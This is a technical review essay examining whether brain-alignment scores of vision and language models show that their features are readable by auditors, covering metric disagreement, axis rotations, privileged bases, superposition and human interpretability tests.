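Because scores converge on a plateau, a high score reveals little about what kind of model produced it. An earlier study, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, found that all the architectures it tested explained human inferotemporal cortex equally well after training and fitting. Fitting, which adjusts the weight of each of a model's features, improved the match by 124 per cent because the networks contained many of the right features but not in the brain's proportions.

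Diaz (2025) used fMRI and RSA to compare AlexNet, the eight-layer classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, with DINOv2 and several of the top models on Brain-Score. AlexNet matched or beat them in every brain region tested. In one region, every model left a substantial part of the reliable activity unexplained.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second clips. The study treated a model as tied with the top-scoring model if its average score fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the top model's average. That interval came from repeatedly resampling the ten people and recalculating the top model's average.

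Most brain regions had several winners by this rule. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores. Two versions of CLIP with quite different architectures scored nearly as high, as did VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from pictures. The intervals are wide because the study had only ten people, and a larger study might separate some of these models. For now, brain scores give little basis for choosing among them.

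The same models can also look much more or less brain-like depending on the measure. With neural predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between one person's brain and another's in almost every region. With RSA, the largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 57 per cent of that person-to-person similarity in V1, the first area of visual cortex, and 30 per cent in an area that responds to faces.

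One explanation for the ties is that natural pictures have strong regularities, which any good visual system has to capture. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, considers how far the idea of one universal representation applies to the brain. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* identifies dimensions that recur in networks with very different designs. Höfling and colleagues suggest that models and brains share this general-purpose description of the visual world but use it differently. If so, an intermediate score mostly reflects what all competent visual systems share.

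### Tests that separate tied models

Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares a model with many brain regions at once. They measure how similar one person's activity in a region such as V1 is to the activity in each of 19 regions of another person's brain. These 19 scores form the region's profile. A region's profile is similar across people, and for some regions it also resembles the brain's physical wiring. A model layer that really resembles V1 should have V1's profile too.

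For example, suppose one person's V1 scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 against four regions of another person's brain, beginning with V1. Model A scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 against the same regions, and model B scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Both models score 0.5 on V1. But each of A's scores is half the human V1's, so their profiles have a correlation of 1, while the correlation for B is −0.22.

No model in the study matched the human profiles as closely as people's profiles matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, matched the profiles poorly in most regions. Höfling and colleagues found that, in most regions, few models were among the best on both the ordinary score and the profile.

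When scored by neural predictivity, the V-JEPA 2 models predicted V1 about as well as they predicted later areas. A good model of V1 should predict later areas less well, because their neurons respond to more complex things. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can predict brain activity well without being a good account of how the brain works. A layer that predicts early and late areas equally well probably contains edges, textures and objects all at once, so an inspector can't infer from its match with V1 that its features are as simple as V1's.

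Another way to separate tied models is to use them to control brain activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes work in which researchers used leading models to design images meant to make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys. The models had seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but they differed on this test, which is harder because it doesn't rely on the ordinary photographs on which all the models agree.

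Some differences between brains and models appear only when the experiment changes. After people watch steady movement in one direction, a still object seems to shift the opposite way. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode...*, found that the object position encoded by monkeys' inferotemporal neurons shifts too. Standard image networks, recurrent networks and current video models all encoded the object's position accurately, but none showed the shift. Benchmarks that average the responses to separate still pictures can't detect this kind of difference.

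### Backgrounds

A model can also predict a neuron's response for the wrong reason. One of the standard Brain-Score datasets contains 3,200 pictures of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, such as a car in front of a forest. Because the backgrounds are unrelated to the objects, the score should mainly reflect how the model represents the objects. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested this in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*.

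Researchers used Brain-Score's own code to fit the regression weights for four models, then tested the predictions on 168 pairs of pictures. In the control condition, the model got the same picture that the monkey had seen. In the other condition, it got the same object from the same angle but on a different background. The share of neural variation that the models explained fell by more than half when the background changed, which suggests that the predictions did not depend on the object alone.

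Feather and colleagues reply that inferotemporal neurons carry information about other aspects of a scene, including its background, as well as the identity of objects. Even a perfect copy of the monkey's cortex would therefore make worse predictions if it were shown a forest when the monkey had seen a beach. This is a good reason not to treat the drop as proof that models and brains differ. A fairer test would replace the model with a second monkey and measure how much worse a real brain's predictions get when the background changes.

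Despite the objection, a high score on this dataset still doesn't support the usual interpretation that a model and a monkey represent objects in the same way, because much of the score comes from something else. This matters for audits because a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them has a fault that an auditor hopes to find, yet information about grass could raise its brain score.

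### Textures

Texture is another possible source of high scores. People identify objects mainly by shape, whereas many image networks rely more on texture. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture are correlated, since dog-shaped things usually have fur. As Malhotra and Bowers point out, a network that encodes only the fur could therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to the shape.

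Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, used a network's features to predict people's brain responses, recorded with EEG. They gave the network both original pictures and versions that kept the local patterns but scrambled their arrangement, so that a dog became patches of fur. Features from the scrambled pictures predicted the responses as well as features from the originals did, so the overall shape of the object seems to have added nothing to the prediction.

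EEG combines activity from large areas of cortex, so it could miss responses to shape that electrodes inside the brain would pick up. But a newer study, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about human visual processing. If that conclusion is right, it would help explain why better classifiers are not reliably better at predicting brain activity, because a model can get better at recognising objects without representing textures any differently.

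Networks that match the brain on texture may be reproducing something the brain does, since Loke and colleagues note that human visual cortex itself appears to represent objects in a texture-like way. But a shared code for textures such as fur and metal does not give an inspector the features they hope to find, such as "dog" and "wheel".

A good brain score also doesn't mean that a network represents textures as people perceive them. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, measured how well correlations between a network's features capture the way textures look to people. They expected that networks regarded as better models of the visual system might do better, but found no connection. A network can therefore share enough texture information with the brain to predict its activity and still group textures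 differently than people do.

### Disagreement between measures

A model that does well on one test of brain-likeness may not do well on others, which suggests that brain-likeness is not a single property. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* compared the scores of 80 vision models on 69 neural and behavioural measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Correlations between neural and behavioural scores were generally low, and some were negative. Measures of the same kind agreed better with each other, especially behavioural tests that used the same pictures.

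The disagreement affects which models appear most brain-like. Behavioural scores varied more between models than neural scores did, so they had more influence on Brain-Score's overall average. They explained 95 per cent of the variation in it, while neural scores explained 33 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because the two scores overlap.) The top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural tests. Ordering the models by average rank instead of average score produced a ranking that had a correlation of just 0.47 with the original.

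The study also measured human-similarity alignment by scoring each model on how well it predicted which of three photographs people would choose as the odd one out. Surprisingly, these scores were more closely related to scores for matching V1, which responds mainly to edges, than to scores for matching inferotemporal cortex, which represents whole objects. A second measure, based on which parts of a picture people and models use, had no significant correlation with any other measure. A model's brain score is therefore a poor guide to whether it groups things as people do.

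Some disagreements come from the mathematics of the measures rather than from the data. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet with the ventral, dorsal and lateral visual streams of the human brain. The three streams' representations looked similar under neural predictivity and RSA, which ignore rotations of a model's axes. A measure that is sensitive to the axes gave a score of 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.058 and 0.047 for the other two, close to the level of an untrained network.

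### The case for the scores

Defenders of brain benchmarks accept many of these findings but draw a different conclusion. Feather and colleagues want researchers to replace a benchmark with a harder one once many models come close to the brain-to-brain level. There are fewer ways to succeed on a harder test, so it should separate models that tied on the old one. Feather and colleagues also want researchers to use several measures for each model. On this view, low correlations between measures are a reason to report them separately rather than abandon them.

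They also respond to the worry that researchers will learn to raise the scores without making models more brain-like, as often happens when a measure becomes a target. If that were happening, scores would keep climbing, but they have flattened or fallen. The largest improvements came from general advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better training methods, not from tricks aimed at the benchmarks. This is a fair description of the past, but it is less reassuring about a future in which developers train models to get a high brain score because they believe it makes the models safer.

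Another criticism is that regression may favour models whose activity varies in many independent ways, whether or not they resemble the brain. Feather and colleagues cite results from several species and brain areas in which this property did not explain the scores. They also point out that regression and RSA tend to show the same large trends. For example, both score trained networks above the hand-designed models that came before them. This is compatible with the poor agreement described above, because the two measures can still rank modern networks differently.

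Feather and colleagues make a more limited claim about interpretability than that brain-like models are easier to audit. They argue that a network that predicts a brain area well is a convenient stand-in for it, because researchers can record every unit and repeat any experiment. Explanations of the network may then help explain the brain. They also suggest that findings about a model's internals should hold across individuals, since otherwise they may be accidents of one system. But they call interpretability subjective, and note that brain models built from simple, mathematically interpretable features have predicted neural activity poorly. One reason they give is that real populations of neurons are varied and hard to interpret. If so, a model could become harder to interpret as it becomes more like the brain.

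### Choosing a model by its score

An auditor who wants a readable model can't rely on the brain score to find it, because models with the same score can differ in almost every other way. For example, two models could both score 0.6 even though people can correctly predict what a feature responds to 80 per cent of the time in one and only 55 per cent of the time in the other.

The score could still be useful if more brain-like models were more readable on average, and there is some evidence that they are. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, analysed 162 models and found that the dimensions they have in common are more interpretable than those found in only a few. Models with more of these common dimensions also predict inferotemporal cortex better. But this trend doesn't help an auditor much in choosing between two of the best models,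 whose scores may differ by less than switching measures would change them. The auditor would have to test directly how well people understand each model's features.

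## Can two models share a geometry and differ in how readable they are?

Two models can have exactly the same geometry even if only one is easy to read unit by unit. In the four-picture example, a 45-degree rotation left every distance unchanged but turned the first unit from an animal detector into one that responds to all four pictures. The truck and the dog now activate it most strongly, and no obvious name covers both.

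The second unit stays fairly readable because it becomes positive for vehicles and negative for animals. With only two units, there isn't much to mix, but in a layer of 768, a random rotation makes every new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones.

The distances stay the same for any representation, not just this one. A rotation multiplies each representation by a matrix Q whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For two inputs with representations x and y, the squared distance after the rotation is

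|Qx − Qy|² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = |x − y|²

RSA on straight-line distances uses only those distances from the model, and rotation preserves them, so a model and all its rotated copies get the same score. The model's behaviour need not change either. If the next layer multiplies x by the weights W, an engineer can replace W with WQᵀ after rotating x to Qx and get the same result, since WQᵀQx = Wx. An auditor couldn't tell from the outputs or the RSA score that the units had become harder to read.

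### Rotating a trained network

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tried this on a version of AlexNet that classified scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They studied the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Each unit produces a map of where in the picture it responds.

To find out what each unit detected, Bau and colleagues assembled images with pixels labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its own top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the labelled areas for every concept. The score for a unit and a concept is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a unit's marked places cover 3 million pixels across all the images, lamps cover 2 million, and the two share 1 million, then together they cover 4 million and the score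 is 0.25. The researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, and rated the layer by how many different concepts had a detector.

The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This conflicts with the default view at the time, that a random mixture of units is as meaningful as a single unit. If that view were right, a rotation should replace some concepts with others without reducing their number.

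The rotated layer still contained the same information. In a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above it from scratch. The network classified 51.7 per cent of scenes correctly with the rotated layer and 51.9 per cent with the original. They concluded that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from accuracy.

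Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's activity during training. Adding it to AlexNet barely changed accuracy (50.5 per cent instead of 50.0) but markedly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns, though they didn't test this.

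The number of detectors is only a rough measure of readability. It misses any concept that isn't on the list, and it can differ from an inspector's impression. For example, the best head detector in the rotated layer looked convincing in the pictures that activated it most strongly but matched heads less well across the whole collection. Someone who saw only the top pictures would have been too confident in the label.

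The experiment also concerns only inspectors who read individual units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions in a layer's activity, which a rotation moves but doesn't destroy. The rotation doesn't affect the error in reconstructing that activity, so an SAE could in principle learn the same features from the rotated copy. If two models had the same distances between all possible inputs, one would be a rotated, mirrored or shifted copy of the other, and an SAE could find the same features in both. Real RSA scores are much weaker evidence of a shared geometry, because they compare the order of distances for a limited set of pictures and are seldom close to 1. Two models with equal brain scores can therefore differ in their features as well as their axes.

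### Do separately trained networks share axes?

Bau and colleagues rotated their network on purpose, and the argument would matter less if training always led to much the same axes. Khosla and Williams distinguish two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, separately trained networks may arrive at similar geometries, but their axes point in random directions relative to one another. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the axes tend to agree too.

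To test this, they trained the same small image classifier from different random starting points and compared the networks by soft matching, which pairs individual units. As they gradually rotated one network, the match got steadily worse. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference on average. Networks with different designs, or trained on different sets of pictures, also had more similar axes than expected by chance.

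Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to the brain. They call axes privileged if different systems match better on those axes than on rotated versions of them. They found such axes shared between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. In their study, comparing axes also distinguished models that standard measures score about equally.

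*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* compared several networks that learned without labels. They were about equally good at predicting neurons in MT, a brain area that responds to movement, but single neurons corresponded more closely to single internal variables in the hierarchical networks. Models can therefore predict neurons about equally well and still differ in their axes, which should worry anyone who audits a model by inspecting individual units.

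Other results suggest that axes converge only partly. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that two separately trained networks can look like reordered copies of each other in an indirect test, but the resemblance disappears when researchers compare them neuron by neuron. People's brains may also share fewer axes than directions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that only the first ten or so of the dimensions people share appeared in the same places in different brains. The rest, which carry most of the information about the pictures, could be found only after the researchers rotated each person's data separately. Some of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of lining up brains of different shapes, according to the study.

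### Why some axes might be special

If a network had only weights and no nonlinear functions, its axes would be arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* gives the example of two layers of weights in a row, in which a unit could represent any feature without changing the output. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which ties the calculation to particular axes.

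*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this idea with nonlinear functions that favour directions other than those of the individual units. After training, the activity clustered around the favoured directions instead of those of the units. The choice of function can therefore determine which directions the activity clusters around.

Sharing axes may also help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The networks that matched were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the reward used soft matching, which is sensitive to what a layer represents as well as to its axes, so the networks rewarded for avoiding the match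 may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

Nonlinear functions can't be the whole explanation. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used image models to predict one person's fMRI responses, then repeated the prediction with only the units that had contributed most. In some transformers, a small group of units predicted the responses much better than an equally small group from a randomly rotated copy, even though the layers had no nonlinear function at their output. Among transformers of the same design, the effect was stronger in those that had learned from captions or unlabelled pictures than in those that had learned to classify ImageNet.

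### Language models

Many researchers assume that the axes of a language model are arbitrary and that only directions carry meaning. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 12 models from six families. The models have up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For the comparison with the brain, they used fMRI recordings of people reading 627 sentences in two experiments. They paired each voxel in the language network with the model unit whose responses correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on passages they had not used for the pairing. They then rotated each model's activations at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it fell for all 12 models in both. RSA on straight-line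 distances would not have detected this drop, because the rotation preserves every distance.

The effect is reliable but small. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in a voxel. Low correlations are normal when a single unit predicts a single noisy voxel, but they still mean that very few units can be close copies of anything in the recordings.

de Varda and colleagues also compared the models with one another and with properties that linguists can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original axes matched better than rotated ones in both comparisons. Predicting the linguistic properties also relied on fewer units in the original models than in the rotated copies, which would leave an inspector with fewer units to examine.

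They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. For the linguistic properties, it did far better than the original axes in all 12 models, and one rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tests at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is the reverse of what Bau and colleagues did to AlexNet, since a rotation can make a language model's units correspond more closely to properties people have names for without changing any distances. The models' own axes are more readable than random ones but far less readable than the best available.

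The gap between original and optimal axes is much smaller in vision networks and sensory cortex. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse, since the same units have to represent grammar, word meaning and reasoning. If so, evidence from image models will overstate how readable the original axes are in the language models that most audits concern.

### A theorem about shared axes

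In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give conditions under which networks must share axes. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's, which is close to what neural predictivity measures. Two layers are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from order and scale. They proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task is hard enough, the networks are also strongly aligned at the first of those layers.

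The proof relies on the nonlinear function between the layers. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose network A has two units and network B is the same network rotated by 45 degrees. The table shows both networks' activity for four inputs.

| Input | A before ReLU | B before ReLU | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
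| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.4) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, a linear formula converts A's activity into B's. After it, A still distinguishes all four inputs, but B gives the same response to the second and fourth, so no formula can recover A's activity from B's. If A's next layer uses the difference between those two inputs, the two networks won't match there. If two networks match both before and after the ReLU, one can't be a rotated copy of the other in this way.

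This works only for units that are in use. With ReLU, a unit is in use if it is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. A unit that is always positive passes through the ReLU unchanged, so its axis remains free to rotate.

Yamins and Nayebi define the hardness of a task by how many units a layer must use to perform it. Let d be the number of units in the layer and m the smallest number that a network of that design can use and still reach a given level of performance. At least m/d of the layer's axes must then match those of the other network. For example, if a task requires 600 units in a layer of 768, at least 78 per cent of the layer's axes have counterparts in the other network.

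A second theorem explains why networks might be weakly aligned. If two networks agree at their last layer, the agreement spreads backwards through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It requires the networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what others in its layer do. Exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings.

Some evidence fits this account. In AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting points, activity diverged after each nonlinear step and became similar again after the next set of weights. If brains are also minimal solutions to hard tasks, a model that does the same tasks should share the brain's axes as well as its geometry. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice between similarity measures is "a bit moot".

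### Do large models meet the conditions?

Nobody has measured what share of its units a large model needs for a real task. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the share is probably moderate or high. A model can have far more connection strengths than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer, because each layer has relatively few. For example, a common size of vision transformer represents each patch of a picture with only 768 units, which is few for everything a photograph can show. Language models also keep improving as they get bigger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because a model can improve with size while part of every layer stays redundant. Yamins and Nayebi propose to measure the share by narrowing layers or deleting units and checking how much performance drops.

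Real networks also agree only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the theorem for this case, in which the guaranteed share of matching axes shrinks with the square of the disagreement. The formula contains constants they did not calculate, so it doesn't yet predict how many axes a particular pair of models should share. They also leave open whether training steers networks towards the rare exceptions.

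The design of transformers is another obstacle. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. The stream has no unit-by-unit nonlinear step, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has special axes. The theorem does apply to two components inside each layer, the attention heads, which combine information from different words, and the small networks that process each word separately. An auditor relying on the theorem would have to inspect those components.

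De Varda and colleagues found their weakly privileged axes in the residual stream, so the theorem can't account for their result. They think the cause may be Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each connection strength separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. In one family of models, the original axes had almost no advantage before training and gained most of it late in training, which suggests that the models' design contributes little.

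If the conditions held fully, different similarity measures would rank models nearly the same. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison in which the correlation across models was 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. The measures agree fairly well, but the choice between them still matters.

One reason they give for the disagreement is that models can share axes and differ in geometry. If the four-picture model had a hundred copies of its animal unit, differences along that axis would count ten times as much (√100 = 10), and the RSA correlation with the brain would fall from 0.94 to 0.77, just as it did when the unit's activity was ten times larger. An inspector would still find the same two kinds of unit. Yamins and Nayebi recommend removing such duplication before comparing geometries.

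The theorem's main gap for auditing is that it addresses a unit's use but not its meaning. A unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars can satisfy every condition. Two networks could share that unit exactly, and it would be equally confusing in both.

### The same features in different mixtures

Superposition can make two systems look different even when they represent the same things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers a similarity score based on pairing units. Suppose one system has a unit for fur alone, and the closest unit in the other system responds equally to fur, wheels and sky. If these three features vary independently and by the same amount, the second unit is (fur + wheels + sky)/√3 in standardised form, and its correlation with the fur unit is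 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features, the correlation is 1/√n, so four give 0.5 and nine give 0.33.

Tangled systems don't necessarily match each other any better. If a unit in one system combines features 1 and 2, and the matching unit in the other combines features 2 and 3, their correlation is 0.5 because they share only one feature.

Longon and colleagues tested whether such mismatches arise in practice by training pairs of toy networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting points, but they mixed their shared features differently, and almost every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing the features of SAEs trained on each network instead raised the matching score sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for the pair with 8, perhaps because those two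 networks had kept fewer features in common.

The results for full-sized image classifiers were also mostly positive. SAEs improved the match between separately trained networks in the deep layers of both designs tested, but made it worse in a middle layer of one of them. Middle layers may contain simpler features that are already less tangled, in which case the SAE mainly adds errors.

SAE features also predicted brain responses better than the networks' original units did. Longon and colleagues used two pretrained classifiers to predict fMRI responses in the later part of the ventral stream. Replacing the units with SAE features increased the score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and by 3.5 per cent for a vision transformer. These figures are for one of four people, and the other three showed similar patterns. The SAEs had learned only from the networks' activity,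 not from brain data.

Weighted sums can't fully separate three features that share two units, even though regression can choose any weights. In the earlier 120-degree example, when only the first feature is present, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5. An SAE can set those readings to zero, but a linear formula can't, so they affect its prediction.

Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have built new features that happen to match the brain, instead of recovering ones the network already had. The result is still encouraging for auditors because it suggests that a tool for making models readable can bring them closer to the brain. It doesn't show that bringing a model closer to the brain makes it more readable.

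Measures that don't pair units have the same problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that superposition also lowers scores from RSA, CKA and linear regression. If two systems each mix the same n features at random into m units, the expected RSA score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 units, the score is about 0.09, which makes the two systems look almost unrelated. Yet by Liu and colleagues' criterion, all the features could still be recovered if only about ten were active at a time.

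Superposition can reverse similarity rankings. In simulations, some pairs of systems that shared only part of their features scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. A model with a lower brain-similarity score may therefore share more features with the brain than a model with a higher one.

Random mixing is the worst case, and Liu and colleagues point out that real systems may differ less. Neurons in early visual cortex and neurons that respond to faces have similar preferences across individuals and even species. When Liu and colleagues tested pairs of pretrained image models, SAE features from one model usually predicted the other model better than the first model's raw units did. But they had trained each pair of SAEs jointly, partly on reconstructing one model's activity from the other's features, so some of the improvement came from the training setup.

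Superposition might also produce the correlation between brain similarity and readability that supporters of brain alignment expect. Heavier superposition makes units harder to read and, in these calculations, lowers a model's similarity to other systems. Among models with the same features, those with less superposition could then be both more readable and more brain-like. Longon and colleagues speculate that heavier superposition in the most accurate classifiers might explain why their brain scores stopped rising. If superposition does produce the correlation, it would help an auditor to reduce the superposition or undo it with an SAE, and the higher brain score would be a by-product.

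### How readable is the brain?

The argument for copying the brain's axes depends on those axes being readable, and some are. De Varda and colleagues mention cells in primary visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle, and neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or object presented in several formats. A model that shared these axes would have units an inspector could name.

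Other neurons show mixed selectivity, much like units in a model that respond to several unrelated things. In the frontal lobes of monkeys, many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once, and their preferences change with the task's context and demands. The human language network may work similarly, since the same regions support both grammar and word meaning. The parts of the brain that deal with goals and language are presumably the most relevant to auditing a language model, and they seem to be among the hardest to read one neuron at a time.

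Brains may also use superposition. Longon and colleagues see some signs of it in studies that broke brain recordings into underlying patterns and found interpretable ones. One of these studies identified a response to food in human visual cortex. Another, by Klindt and colleagues in 2023, searched for interpretable visual features in both artificial networks and biological recordings. If combinations of neurons turn out to be easier to interpret than individual neurons, neuroscientists face the same problem as auditors and may need the same kind of tool.

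In an fMRI study, the brain's "axes" are voxels, which each pool the activity of a great many neurons. A model unit that matches a voxel therefore resembles this pooled activity, which could have one meaning or many.

An axis can therefore recur in many brains and models without having a single meaning, and de Varda and colleagues say that a privileged axis need not encode just one feature. Suppose that a frontal neuron responds to both the colour of a target and the size of the expected reward, and that one unit in a model reproduces its activity perfectly. The two would match perfectly on any measure that compares axes, but when the unit was active, the inspector still would not know whether a red target or a large reward had caused it to respond.

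## How do researchers measure whether people can understand a feature?

A model unit could match the frontal neuron in the last example perfectly, and an inspector could still not understand what the unit represents. Similarity scores therefore can't replace tests of what people understand. Researchers have used several such tests since 2017. These tests set different standards for understanding, so a feature can pass one and fail another.

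### Matching labelled concepts

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation experiment on AlexNet, counts a unit as understandable if the places where it responds overlap enough with areas that people have labelled, such as lamps. No inspector takes part, so the method relies on the assumption that people will understand a unit if its responses match a concept that already has a name.

Bau and colleagues checked this assumption by showing people 15 images for each unit, highlighting the patches that activated it most strongly, and asking whether a phrase described most of those patches. They used only units that people had already named. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the method's labels and 82 per cent of those written by people. The method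 scored lower there because the image collection had too few colour and texture labels to describe most of the units.

### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested people's understanding directly by asking them to predict what units in the image classifier InceptionV1 would respond to. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and participants had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

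The main purpose was to evaluate feature visualisations, synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts until a unit responds as strongly as possible. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when shown these images as examples, and 92 per cent when shown ordinary photographs. Without examples, they were close to chance. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who had not.

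These scores are close to the best that people could achieve, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to make success as likely as possible. They reported that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and didn't know how the participants had done it. Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The researchers cautioned that success on this task doesn't show whether such example images help with other tasks, such as comparing different networks.

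Participants can also pass the test when a unit has more than one meaning. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the nine examples will probably include some of each, and a participant can match a new cat to the cats without working out what the unit does overall.

### Nine models, one level

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine models. The researchers had two reasons to expect larger models and models trained on more data to be easier to understand. Having more units reduces the need for superposition, and models trained on more data tend to classify pictures more like people do, perhaps because they rely on features more like those people use.

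The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Differences in size, training data, architecture and training method did not clearly make models easier to understand. No model was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then.

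Models whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to understand either. This is evidence against the idea that human-like models are easier to understand, although classifying pictures as people do differs from representing them as a brain does. One model made robust to adversarial inputs was easier to understand than its ordinary counterpart when people were shown synthetic examples, but photographs still helped far more.

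Even 80 per cent accuracy overstates how well people understood the units. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with less extreme photographs in the middle of the screen, starting with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original test were not always easy in this one. Participants had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images.

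### Replacing people with a similarity function

Testing every unit in InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program tuned to agree with people's judgments of how alike two images look.

For each of the two photographs in a trial, the method calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let Δ₊ be the result for the right answer and Δ₋ the result for the wrong one. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

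p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that brings the scores into the same range as people's. Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. If the wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, Δ₋ is −0.1. With α set to 5, p is σ(2) = 0.88. If the two photographs matched the examples equally well, p would be 0.5. The average over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

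The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's results across models and 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human data. They also predicted new results. Zimmermann and colleagues selected the units with the highest and lowest scores in two models and tested 236 people on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

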